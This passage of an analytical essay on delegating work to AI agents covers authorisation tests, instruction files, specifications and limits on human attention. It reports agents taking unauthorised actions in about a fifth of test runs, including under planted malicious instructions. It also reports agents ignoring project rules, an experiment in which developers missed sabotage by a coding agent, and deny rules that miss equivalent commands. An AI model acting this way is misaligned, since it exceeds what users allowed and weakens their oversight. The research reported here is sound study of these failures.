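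The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses. In 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs, the agent took an action outside its authority. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the 24 combinations. The tasks put agents under pressures known to cause such failures, so the overall rate isn't an estimate for everyday use.

Checking the finished work wouldn't have caught most of these failures, since 19.1 percent of the runs that completed the task also overstepped. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when malicious instructions were planted in their materials (17.6 percent). In one of the ordinary pressures, which closely resembles Yue's inbox, a large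 collection of material causes the agent to lose an early detail about what it may do.

Agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 percent of the other runs. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of work. Asking may not have caused the difference, because the runs in which an agent asked may have differed in other ways, such as how obvious the limit was. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action the agent proposed, whereas a tired person might have approved some.

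### Are these interfaces too thin to matter?

A sceptic could conclude from these mechanisms that almost all the difficulty is in the model. AskUserQuestion displays a few multiple-choice questions, MCP passes along a form, and A2A adds a label to a task. None of them helps an agent notice that "quarter" is ambiguous or decide whether to ask about it.

The authorisation tests give this view some support. All the agents could ask the user, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so before finishing in 45.6 percent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3 percent. Average overstepping rates also varied more between models (15.4 to 23.7 percent) than between harnesses (18.1 to 19.7 percent).

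Some effects were larger than those averages. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5 percent of runs in one harness and 18.9 percent in another. The harnesses differed in their instructions, tools and handling of long conversations, so the test can't identify which difference mattered. Zhang and colleagues also left the unauthorised actions technically possible to see what agents would do without controls. Their comparison therefore excludes the part of a harness that can block an action the model attempts. A deny rule that matches the text of one command can still miss another command with the same effect.

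Experiments that keep the model the same and change how it can interact provide more direct evidence about goals. Agents did much better in SWE-Clar when they could question the client, which shows the value of being able to ask at all. Even a crude chat window would probably provide most of that benefit. The form of the interaction can matter too. In one case, showing plans to a simulated traveller worked better than asking about her preferences.

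The sceptic is therefore mostly right about goals the user has already formed. Once the head of sales has a way to answer, a better form won't help if the model never asks which quarter she means. The harness can help much more with permissions, because a rule can block an email to the board even if the model fails to act on her wish to approve it first.

Thin interfaces are a more serious problem when the user's goal is still unformed. A list of four options works for choosing the quarter, but someone deciding whether to defend a product line may need to read two drafts side by side, move a paragraph from one to the other, and return to the first the next day. Anthropic leaves such interactions to custom tools, and MCP deliberately keeps its forms simple so that clients can display them easily. A model might learn that two drafts would help this person more than another question, but it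 can show them side by side only if somebody has built an interface that allows it.

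## Specifications and instruction files for coding agents

A person who doesn't want to answer the same question every session can write the answer in a file for the agent to read. Programmers use two kinds of file. An instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, stays in the project and lists its conventions and limits, and the harness loads it at the start of each session. A task specification covers one piece of work and describes what to build and how to tell when it is done. If written goals answered enough questions in advance, agents would need few check-ins, and premise 4 would be much weaker.

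Suppose the head of sales wants a tool that produces the sales tables for the board, and a developer at her company gives the job to a coding agent. The project's instruction file might contain these lines:

```
Run the tests with "make test-fast". The full suite takes 25 minutes.
"Quarter" always means the company's financial quarter.
Never put individual salespeople's figures in board papers.
Ask before adding a new software library.
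```

The specification for the tool might look like this:

```
Purpose: let the head of sales produce the board's tables herself.
1. WHEN the user picks a quarter, THE SYSTEM SHALL total sales
   by product line and region.
2. IF a region's figures are missing, THEN THE SYSTEM SHALL
   name the region and produce no tables.
Out of scope: commentary and recommendations.
Done when: the tables for last quarter match last quarter's report.
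```

The instruction file applies to every later job on the project, while the specification covers only this tool.

### From request to code

In spec-driven development, the agent writes a specification with the person before it writes any code. Two well-known tools for this are GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found about 470,000 specification files in 73,000 public projects, 92 percent of them first saved in 2026.

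| Stage | Spec Kit | Kiro | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The agent expands a short description into a specification | The agent writes `requirements.md` | Describes the goal, then corrects the draft |
| Design | The agent writes a technical plan | The agent writes `design.md` | Supplies technical limits and reviews the design |
| Task list | The agent divides the plan into small jobs | The agent writes `tasks.md` | Looks for omissions |
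| Code | The agent does the jobs | The agent does the jobs | Reviews the changes |

GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) makes the user responsible for checking each stage before the next begins. During planning, the user can ask for several versions of the plan to compare. GitHub's *spec kit* lists an optional command, `/speckit.clarify`, for clarifying parts of the request that are still vague.

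Kiro writes requirements in a fixed pattern called EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), like the numbered lines in the example, so that each one can become a test. It also has a faster option called Quick Spec, where the person answers questions at the start and the agent then works through to the task list without asking for approval. Kiro recommends this for features that people already understand well. Quick Spec would suit the sales totals better than a report whose message is undecided.

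### What instruction files contain

*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 open-source projects that had received code from agents. It found instruction files in 66 percent of the more popular projects and 50 percent of the less popular ones.

Instruction files contain mostly technical information. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 2,300 files. About 70 percent gave implementation details, 68 percent described the program's architecture, and 62 percent gave commands for building and running it. Only 14.5 percent covered security. The files also vary widely in length. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025), AGENTS.md files averaged 142 lines, with a standard deviation of 231.

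An agent could discover much of this by looking through the project, but probably not the rule about salespeople's figures.

### Effects on success, cost and speed

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether instruction files help agents complete tasks. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of problems from popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had supplied instruction files. Four agents attempted each task without a file and with a model-written one. On the new tasks, they also tried the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the code passed all the tests.

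| Average over four agents | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on SWE-bench Lite | 48.8% | 48.3% | – |
| Success on the new tasks | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file, though the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. Model-written files raised the cost of a task by 20 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 percent on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by up to 19 percent.

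The paper's first version, from February 2026, was more negative. Its abstract concluded that the files "generally reduce task success rates". InfoQ's *New Research Reassesses the Value of AGENTS.md Files for AI Coding* gives that version's figures as a 3 percent loss with model-written files and a 4 percent gain with developers' files. The revised version drops the conclusion that the files generally do harm but still finds that they raise costs.

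The extra cost came partly from agents following the files' instructions. Agents with a file ran more tests and read more of the project. When the file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with almost never otherwise. Eight of the 12 developer-written files described the project's layout, but these descriptions didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

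Much of the model-written material repeated existing documentation. When the researchers deleted all other documentation and tested three of the agents again, model-written files raised success by 2.7 percent on average. An instruction file therefore seems most useful when it contains something the agent can't find elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting human-written files to such information.

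Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and the median amount of text the model wrote fell by 17 percent. The researchers inspected 50 results to make sure they were serious attempts, but did not test whether the code was correct.

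The studies conflict less than they seem to. Lulla and colleagues measured time and output, while Gloaguen and colleagues measured success, the number of steps and total cost. In Lulla and colleagues' runs, the median number of tokens read and written combined barely changed. Their study was also limited to changes of at most 100 lines and to files that described the project's conventions and structure. Finding the right place to edit is probably a larger share of the work in such short jobs. A difference between agents is a less likely explanation, because both studies ran Codex with a version of GPT-5.2.

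*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a later replication, tested two agents on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code succeeded in 53 percent of attempts without the context file and 56 percent with it. Codex succeeded in 59 percent without it and 57 percent with it. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In one of Khatri's projects, the AGENTS.md file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and attempts finished about 23 percent sooner. The result covers only five tasks, but the warning plausibly saved time by discouraging slow test runs. Since other instructions, such as requests for more tests, add time, the average effect of these files depends on what developers write in them.

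These experiments also provide little evidence about missing goals. A language model wrote detailed descriptions of Gloaguen and colleagues' new tasks and all of Lulla and colleagues' tasks, based on the finished changes and including how the code should behave. This made the tasks easier to score fairly, but it also supplied details that an instruction file might otherwise have provided.

### What passing tests leaves out

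Tests check what a program does, but many instructions concern how a team wants it written or what the team forbids. On the new tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues asked for tests that would accept any solution to the described problem, so a solution could ignore the project's conventions and still pass. In the sales example, a table could have every total correct but also list each salesperson's results. The tests would catch this only if someone had written one for it.

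In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the written rules of 12 open-source projects into 823 automatic checks and applied them to agents' work on 500 tasks. Depending on the model and harness, agents solved 75 to 94 percent of the tasks, but they broke 43 percent of the rules that applied. In one case, the code passed every test but checked true-or-false values in a way the project's guidelines forbid. Some apparent violations were probably faults in the checks, since reviewers accepted only 87 percent of a sample of them.

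The researchers first told agents where to find the rules and asked them to look, but agents tried to open the documents in only 29 percent of runs. The researchers then put the rules in a single file inside the project. Average compliance rose from 57 to 66 percent, while the share of tasks solved fell by less than one percentage point, so test results alone would not have shown the file's benefit.

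The gains were largest for rules that an agent could not have guessed. In one harness, compliance with rules about commits (saved sets of changes) rose from 60 to 87 percent, while compliance with programming style rules rose only from 84 to 85 percent. Models learn common style in training, but commit rules can differ between projects. The web framework Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one. The agent therefore has to get the rule from the project, as the first reading of premise 5 predicts.

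Agents don't always follow written rules. Even with the instruction file, they broke about a third of the rules that applied. Voria and colleagues checked 2,053 instructions against changes that agents had made in real projects. Agents always followed 54 percent of the instructions when they were relevant, and never followed 37 percent. The median instruction had only three relevant changes to check, and only 71 percent of a sample of the programs used to check compliance worked as intended. Still, the pattern held when the researchers counted only instructions with at least five relevant changes.

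Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents generally obey the files, but they based this mainly on whether agents used the tools named there. An instruction to use a tool is easier to follow and to observe than a rule about design. Some instructions can't be checked from the finished code. If an agent is told to run the linter, a program that looks for common mistakes, the code looks the same whether or not it did. For a rule that must hold, such as the ban on salespeople's figures, the developer would do better to have the software block any output that breaks it, especially since an agent can lose a standing instruction during a long run.

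### Writing the goal before seeing the result

With a specification, as with a plan, the person has to approve a result before she has seen it. The head of sales might approve "total sales by product line and region" and realise when the first tables appear that the directors will want last year's figures beside them. A more carefully written specification could prevent that, but it can't settle a goal she hasn't yet formed.

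Agarwal and colleagues studied programmers through 21 interviews, online discussions and 266 active projects. The programmers kept revising their specifications as they learned from the code what they needed. When they had only a vague idea, some built a prototype first.

Written goals go out of date. Suppose a company moves the start of its financial year from April to January, and a developer updates the code but not the specification, which still gives the old dates. An agent that later compares the two may decide that the code is wrong and change it back. An automatic comparison can show that a specification and a program disagree, but somebody still has to know which is right.

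Shanto and colleagues found that 40 percent of the instruction files they analysed had only one recorded modification. *Agent READMEs* (2025) similarly found that 59 to 67 percent of files had changed more than once, depending on the type of file. These figures show limited upkeep but don't measure how many files are wrong, because an unchanged file may still be accurate.

Contradictions are easier to demonstrate. Among popular projects with instruction files, 42 percent had them in more than one format for different agents. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections and found that 16 percent gave different guidance. In Dawarich, a location-history application, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specify different programs for checking the formatting of JavaScript code, so the result could depend on which agent a developer uses.

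Specifications go out of date faster when they describe how the program should work internally. Spec Kit and OpenSpec, another popular tool, tell users to leave this out, yet Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 78 percent of specifications include it. Three-quarters of those specifications name particular functions, files, data structures or software versions, which can all change when developers reorganise the code, even if the goal stays the same.

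### How complete can a specification be?

Developers can fill gaps in a specification by writing more, but to settle everything the program does in every situation, they would have to make nearly all the decisions a programmer makes, so writing the specification would be a kind of programming. Some developers accept this. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes a tool called Tessl, with which people maintain the specification and the tool regenerates the code from it. Agarwal and colleagues report that in existing systems a specification can grow larger than the code.

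A specification doesn't need as much detail as a program. "List the regions in alphabetical order" fully determines the order without explaining how to sort. The head of sales can leave out everything she is happy to delegate. A short specification is enough if it contains the decisions that only she can make, but to write one she has to know in advance which decisions those are.

### Drafting by question and revision

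Defenders of specifications can answer that nobody has to write one alone or get it right the first time. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, agents wrote most of the drafts, often after asking questions, and reading a draft showed some people what they hadn't decided. If someone changes a requirement after the design stage, Kiro can update the design and task list to match, and its documentation describes such changes as normal.

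This reply answers much of the objection about timing, but it does so by bringing back interaction with the person. The agent asks clarifying questions, and each draft is a check-in on a page of text, which is usually quicker to correct than a finished program. The specification then records the answers, so the next agent doesn't have to ask again. The person still supplies the information during the work, as premise 4 requires, but supplies more of it before the agent writes any code.

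Agents can improve these drafts by checking the project as they write. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) added such checks to every stage and raised a language-model judge's average score by 0.15 on a five-point scale. The gain is small, and the comparison doesn't show how specifications written either way compare with a plain request.

Evidence that coding agents do better with specifications than with direct requests is weak. Most of the people Agarwal and colleagues studied thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team reported that working from specifications typically used two to three times as many tokens as direct requests and took about twice as long. The team said it couldn't prove the code was better.

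The benefit may come partly from the person thinking the goal through before handing over the work. A developer quoted by InfoQ similarly said that writing a CLAUDE.md file had forced them to put into words what they had previously kept in their head. Agarwal and colleagues propose testing this with three groups of people. One group would write a specification and give it to their agent, another would write one that their agent never sees, and the third would write none. If the second group did nearly as well as the first, the file would matter less than the effort of writing it.

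When the head of sales can't judge a requirement from text alone, the agent could build a rough version of the tool from last quarter's data, let her correct it, and then write the specification from her corrections.

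## Human attention as the limit on delegation

Answering questions, reviewing drafts and writing specifications all take up the user's time. A head of sales with one agent may hardly notice, but if she directs ten, their requests could fill her day. If goals have to come from people, the attention each job needs limits how much work agents can do for one person.

### Fan-out

In the early 2000s, Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall studied how many robots one person can control. They called this number fan-out and estimated it with a simple formula:

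fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator attends to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on the robot before it can work alone again.

Suppose the head of sales has several agents, and each works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of her time. While the first agent works, she can deal with four others, so her fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. If the agents ask half as many questions, each works alone for 40 minutes and her fan-out rises to 9. It would also rise to 9 if they asked as often as before but she took half as long to answer each question.

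Asking fewer questions helps only if the agents can do the work correctly without the answers. If an agent picks the wrong quarter after 5 minutes and works for another 15 before stopping, its neglect time is 5 minutes, because the user can't use the later work. Correcting that work may also take the user longer than answering the question would have.

The formula also assumes that she does nothing else. If an agent works alone for 20 minutes between interactions and each interaction takes 5 minutes of her time, each minute of her attention supports four minutes of agent work. If she can spare two hours a day, her agents can do at most eight hours of work in total, however many she starts.

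### When answers queue

Fan-out assumes that agents take turns needing their supervisor, but two agents may need her at the same time. A standard queueing model, often used for one mechanic who looks after several machines, accounts for this by letting both the time an agent works alone and the length of each interaction vary randomly around their averages. The table assumes that interactions average 5 minutes and that an agent does nothing while it waits.

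| Agents | Average time alone | Average wait before she turns to a question | Agents working at any moment | Share of her time they take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.2 | 80% |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 21 minutes | 3.9 | 99% |
| 5 | 40 minutes | 3 minutes | 4.2 | 52% |
| 9 | 40 minutes | 9 minutes | 6.6 | 83% |

Without queues, each of the five agents would work 20 minutes out of every 25, so an average of four would be working at any moment. With queues, the average is 3.2. Adding four more agents gains her less than one working agent, more than triples the agents' waits, and leaves her no time for anything else. Keeping five agents and halving the number of questions they ask gets more work done than adding four, and leaves her almost half her day.

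Queues also increase the time lost to each question, because the other agents that need her must wait while she answers. An agent that counts only the 5 minutes she spends answering will therefore ask too often. An agent that continues with a guess while it waits avoids the idle time, but the answer may then come too late to be much use.

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe a company that may already have reached this limit. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour worked by the employees directing them. The researchers conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports the study's finding that agents spent 80 percent of the time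 in these sessions waiting for a person.

Both figures depend on what counts as waiting. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the six-to-one ratio is based on a 40-hour work week and excludes waits longer than 30 minutes. Shorter waits may therefore count as agent work. The 80 percent figure could include nights if it has no such cut-off. An agent that worked for five hours of an eight-hour office day would be idle 38 percent of the time, or 79 percent if its user left the session open until the next morning.

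The 80 percent idle figure may well include nights. If the six-to-one ratio counts only the time agents spend working, each employee's agents work 240 hours a week. With agents idle 80 percent of the time, their sessions would be open for 1,200 hours a week. That is 30 sessions at once throughout office hours, or about seven open day and night, and the second seems more likely. It may not be valid to combine the two figures this way, but the 80 percent is weak evidence of how long agents wait while their users are at work.

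Waiting may not matter much either. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle robot ties up expensive equipment, but an idle session costs very little because the model runs only when the harness calls it. Waiting is a problem mainly when it delays work that somebody wanted sooner.

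The amount of text agents produce is stronger evidence. The researchers calculated that, at 250 words a minute, reading everything an employee's agents wrote in a week would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy teams, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody has to read every word, but engineers at Anthropic clearly have to choose what to look at.

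Employees responded by spending more of their interactive sessions on managing agents, which the study calls "meta-work". The share rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026, though this doesn't measure how much working time they spent on it. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) lists examples such as writing specifications for runs with several agents, setting agents to review one another, and building monitors. The number of written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. Some of this work can save attention many times over, as when an instruction answers a question in advance.

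Anthropic is also unusual in that it sells the agents its staff use, and one employee described constant pressure to work fast and use Claude for everything. Few companies will have as many agents per person, so most users probably reach this limit less often.

### Why agents stop and why people interrupt them

The staff study shows that agents wait for people, but not why. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used a model to sort 500,000 completed Claude Code turns by the reason Claude had stopped. These were the most common reasons.

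| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Only 13 percent of the stops were plainly questions about an unclear request. A choice between approaches can also concern the goal, as when an agent asks whether to stop work on the sales tables because regions are missing or leave those regions blank. Other choices are technical, such as which software library to use, and many users would happily leave those to the agent. So between 13 and 48 percent of the stops concerned the goal.

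In 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users changed the requirements partway through in only 5 percent. That 5 percent is similar to the share of *SWE-chat* sessions in which users changed their goal, but it excludes people who changed their minds after Claude had finished.

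Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification on the most complex tasks "more than twice as often as on minimal-complexity tasks". On complex tasks, Claude also asked more often than people interrupted it, but Anthropic doesn't report that it asked twice as often as they interrupted. Summaries often misstate this second comparison. The study also doesn't show that Claude's questions were good, and Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask for things it doesn't need.

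People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving any actions in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer approving each step and instead watching for moments when they need to step in. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they watched no more closely.

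### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as made by the user or by Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only about 20 percent of execution decisions, such as which files to change.

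This division fits premise 4, that the person supplies the goal as the work goes on. It doesn't rule out that agents could have made more of the planning decisions, because a user who types a request has already made a planning decision, even if Claude would have guessed it.

How much attention a job needs also depends on who gives the instructions. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions, and an expert's to about 12. Much of that gap came from differences in the work. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as the type and value of the task, each step up their five-point scale of expertise came with 9 percent more actions per prompt, or about 40 percent more from novice to expert. A head of sales who knows exactly which tables the board expects can probably direct more agents than a new colleague can.

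An experiment suggests that some decisions credited to users may come from the agent. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went along with it 86 percent of the time. Since the choice was random, this high rate can't be explained by the agent reliably favouring the better option.

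Accepting the agent's recommendation sensibly saves attention when the options are about equally good, but it is a problem if the analysts would have chosen differently on their own. In that case, an agent that stops to offer a choice and recommends one option learns less about what the user wants than it appears to, and the user spends time on a decision the agent has largely made.

The February study suggests that people are involved less often as work gets harder. Anthropic had a model examine nearly a million actions by agents that customers run on Claude, and a person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones, probably in part because approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. The true shares may be lower, since the model sometimes counted a person as involved when no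 one was. The figures also don't measure how much time people spent on the actions they were involved in.

### How approval fatigue uses up attention

The fan-out formula treats every minute of attention as equally good, but people tire. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. Approval fatigue is one example. Users also tend to accept a suggestion because a machine made it, and to agree with an answer they saw before forming their own. Over months, they may lose the skill needed to spot mistakes, because the agent now does the work that kept them in practice.

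Two groups concerned with security describe how human reviewers become overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review, and warns that this can go on unnoticed long before anything visibly fails. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness, and that Google DeepMind's researchers expect attackers to cause it deliberately.

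Fatigue can also affect training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later models would then produce more of them, making careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a risk but don't demonstrate it. The problem is similar to one in a system like Cursor's, which would count edits nobody read as successes.

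Their position paper draws on decades of research into automation, much of it about other kinds of machine. They acknowledge the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works.

### Batching and better timing

One remedy is to group requests. Suppose the head of sales spends 5 minutes on each interaction, 3 remembering what the agent was doing and 2 answering its question. Three separate questions take her 15 minutes, but she can answer all three together in 9. If each agent works for an hour between these longer interactions, her fan-out rises from 5 to about 7.7. The agent has to be able to continue without the first two answers, so grouping suits questions about chart labels better than a question about which quarter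 to cover.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar for approvals. The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all its changes at once, so that the user can judge related actions together. Software checks anything that doesn't need judgement, and the agent still has to stop before a consequential step such as emailing the board. But a batch can become too long to read carefully, and the user may then approve it as automatically as she approved the separate prompts.

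Some of their other proposals aim to keep the user alert. She could write down her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which might reduce the kind of influence seen in the analysts' experiment. That won't help much if she has no view yet. Her employer could plant known errors in drafts to see whether she notices them, or rotate the job of overseeing agents among several people. Mitchell and colleagues caution that measuring people this way is workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the results against them.

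Triage, or deciding what needs attention first, helps a user manage the queue of agents' questions. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's staff study compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as a child with a bleeding finger. Hochstein attributes this to agents' poor model of what their users are doing. An agent asking about the order of the charts can wait until the user has dealt with one that is about to send the wrong report.

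### ParallelPilot

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether better tools help people direct several coding agents. They first interviewed 14 experienced developers, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at once. One developer who ran five or six was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Developers also missed questions, and sometimes found later that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

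ParallelPilot runs alongside a developer's usual tools. It plans which tasks can run at the same time without agents editing the same file, keeps summaries of each session, and shows every agent as a card on a dashboard. When an agent needs an answer, its card turns yellow, blinks and displays the question.

Sixteen developers each worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one without. Each app had six tasks to finish in 20 minutes.

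| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Developers completed tasks 63 percent faster with ParallelPilot, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their usual setup. They also reported that keeping track of agents and switching between them took less effort. However, they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that was going wrong.

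The tasks favoured ParallelPilot. All but one task in each app had explicit requirements, the exception being one that needed a product or policy decision, and nobody had to review or merge the code. The developers also watched a short video about managing parallel agents before using the tool, and that advice alone may have helped. So ParallelPilot helps developers make progress on several well-defined jobs at once, but the experiment doesn't show that it saves time when they have to check the results or work out what they themselves want.

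### Stating goals, checking work or lack of trust

A sceptic can agree that attention is scarce but deny that stating goals uses it up. Perhaps people check in out of habit or distrust, or spend most of their time making sure the work is correct. If so, the shortage of attention would be poor evidence for premise 4, and more capable or more trusted agents could relieve it.

Some evidence supports habit as an explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was steady, but if capability were all that mattered, turn length would have jumped with new models. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people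 gave them.

Claude Code also asked for approval of each action by default at that time, so some stops reflected a setting that users hadn't changed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the resulting approval fatigue as a reason for offering a safer alternative to turning off all the prompts. But the staff figures don't separate growing trust from better models. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, which suggests they weren't checking in only out of habit, since they would then probably have interrupted less as they learned to trust it.

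The evidence that checking is the bottleneck is stronger. Anthropic's engineers couldn't read everything their agents write, and corrections were the most common reason for interrupting Claude. People may also need to check more than they do. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

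Suppose the head of sales spends 4 minutes of each 5-minute interaction checking work and 1 minute saying what she wants. Software that halved her checking time would raise her fan-out from 5 to about 7.7, while halving the time she spends saying what she wants would raise it only to 5.4. With no checking, she could direct 21 agents. The February and June studies count stops and decisions, not minutes, so they can't show how people divide their time.

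The division is also less clear in practice. When she reads the draft report, she finds out both whether the sales figures are right and whether she still wants to recommend closing the product line. If a program compared the figures with the database, she might reasonably stop checking them herself, but she would still have to read the argument. Nearly all the evidence here comes from software, where tests can do much of the checking, so people may spend more time on both in other work.

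An experiment could separate the explanations by giving people work that experts had already checked and telling only some of them that it had been checked. If the people who were told finished much sooner, checking was taking up the others' time. The time the informed group still spent choosing between versions or changing their requests would better measure how much attention goals require.
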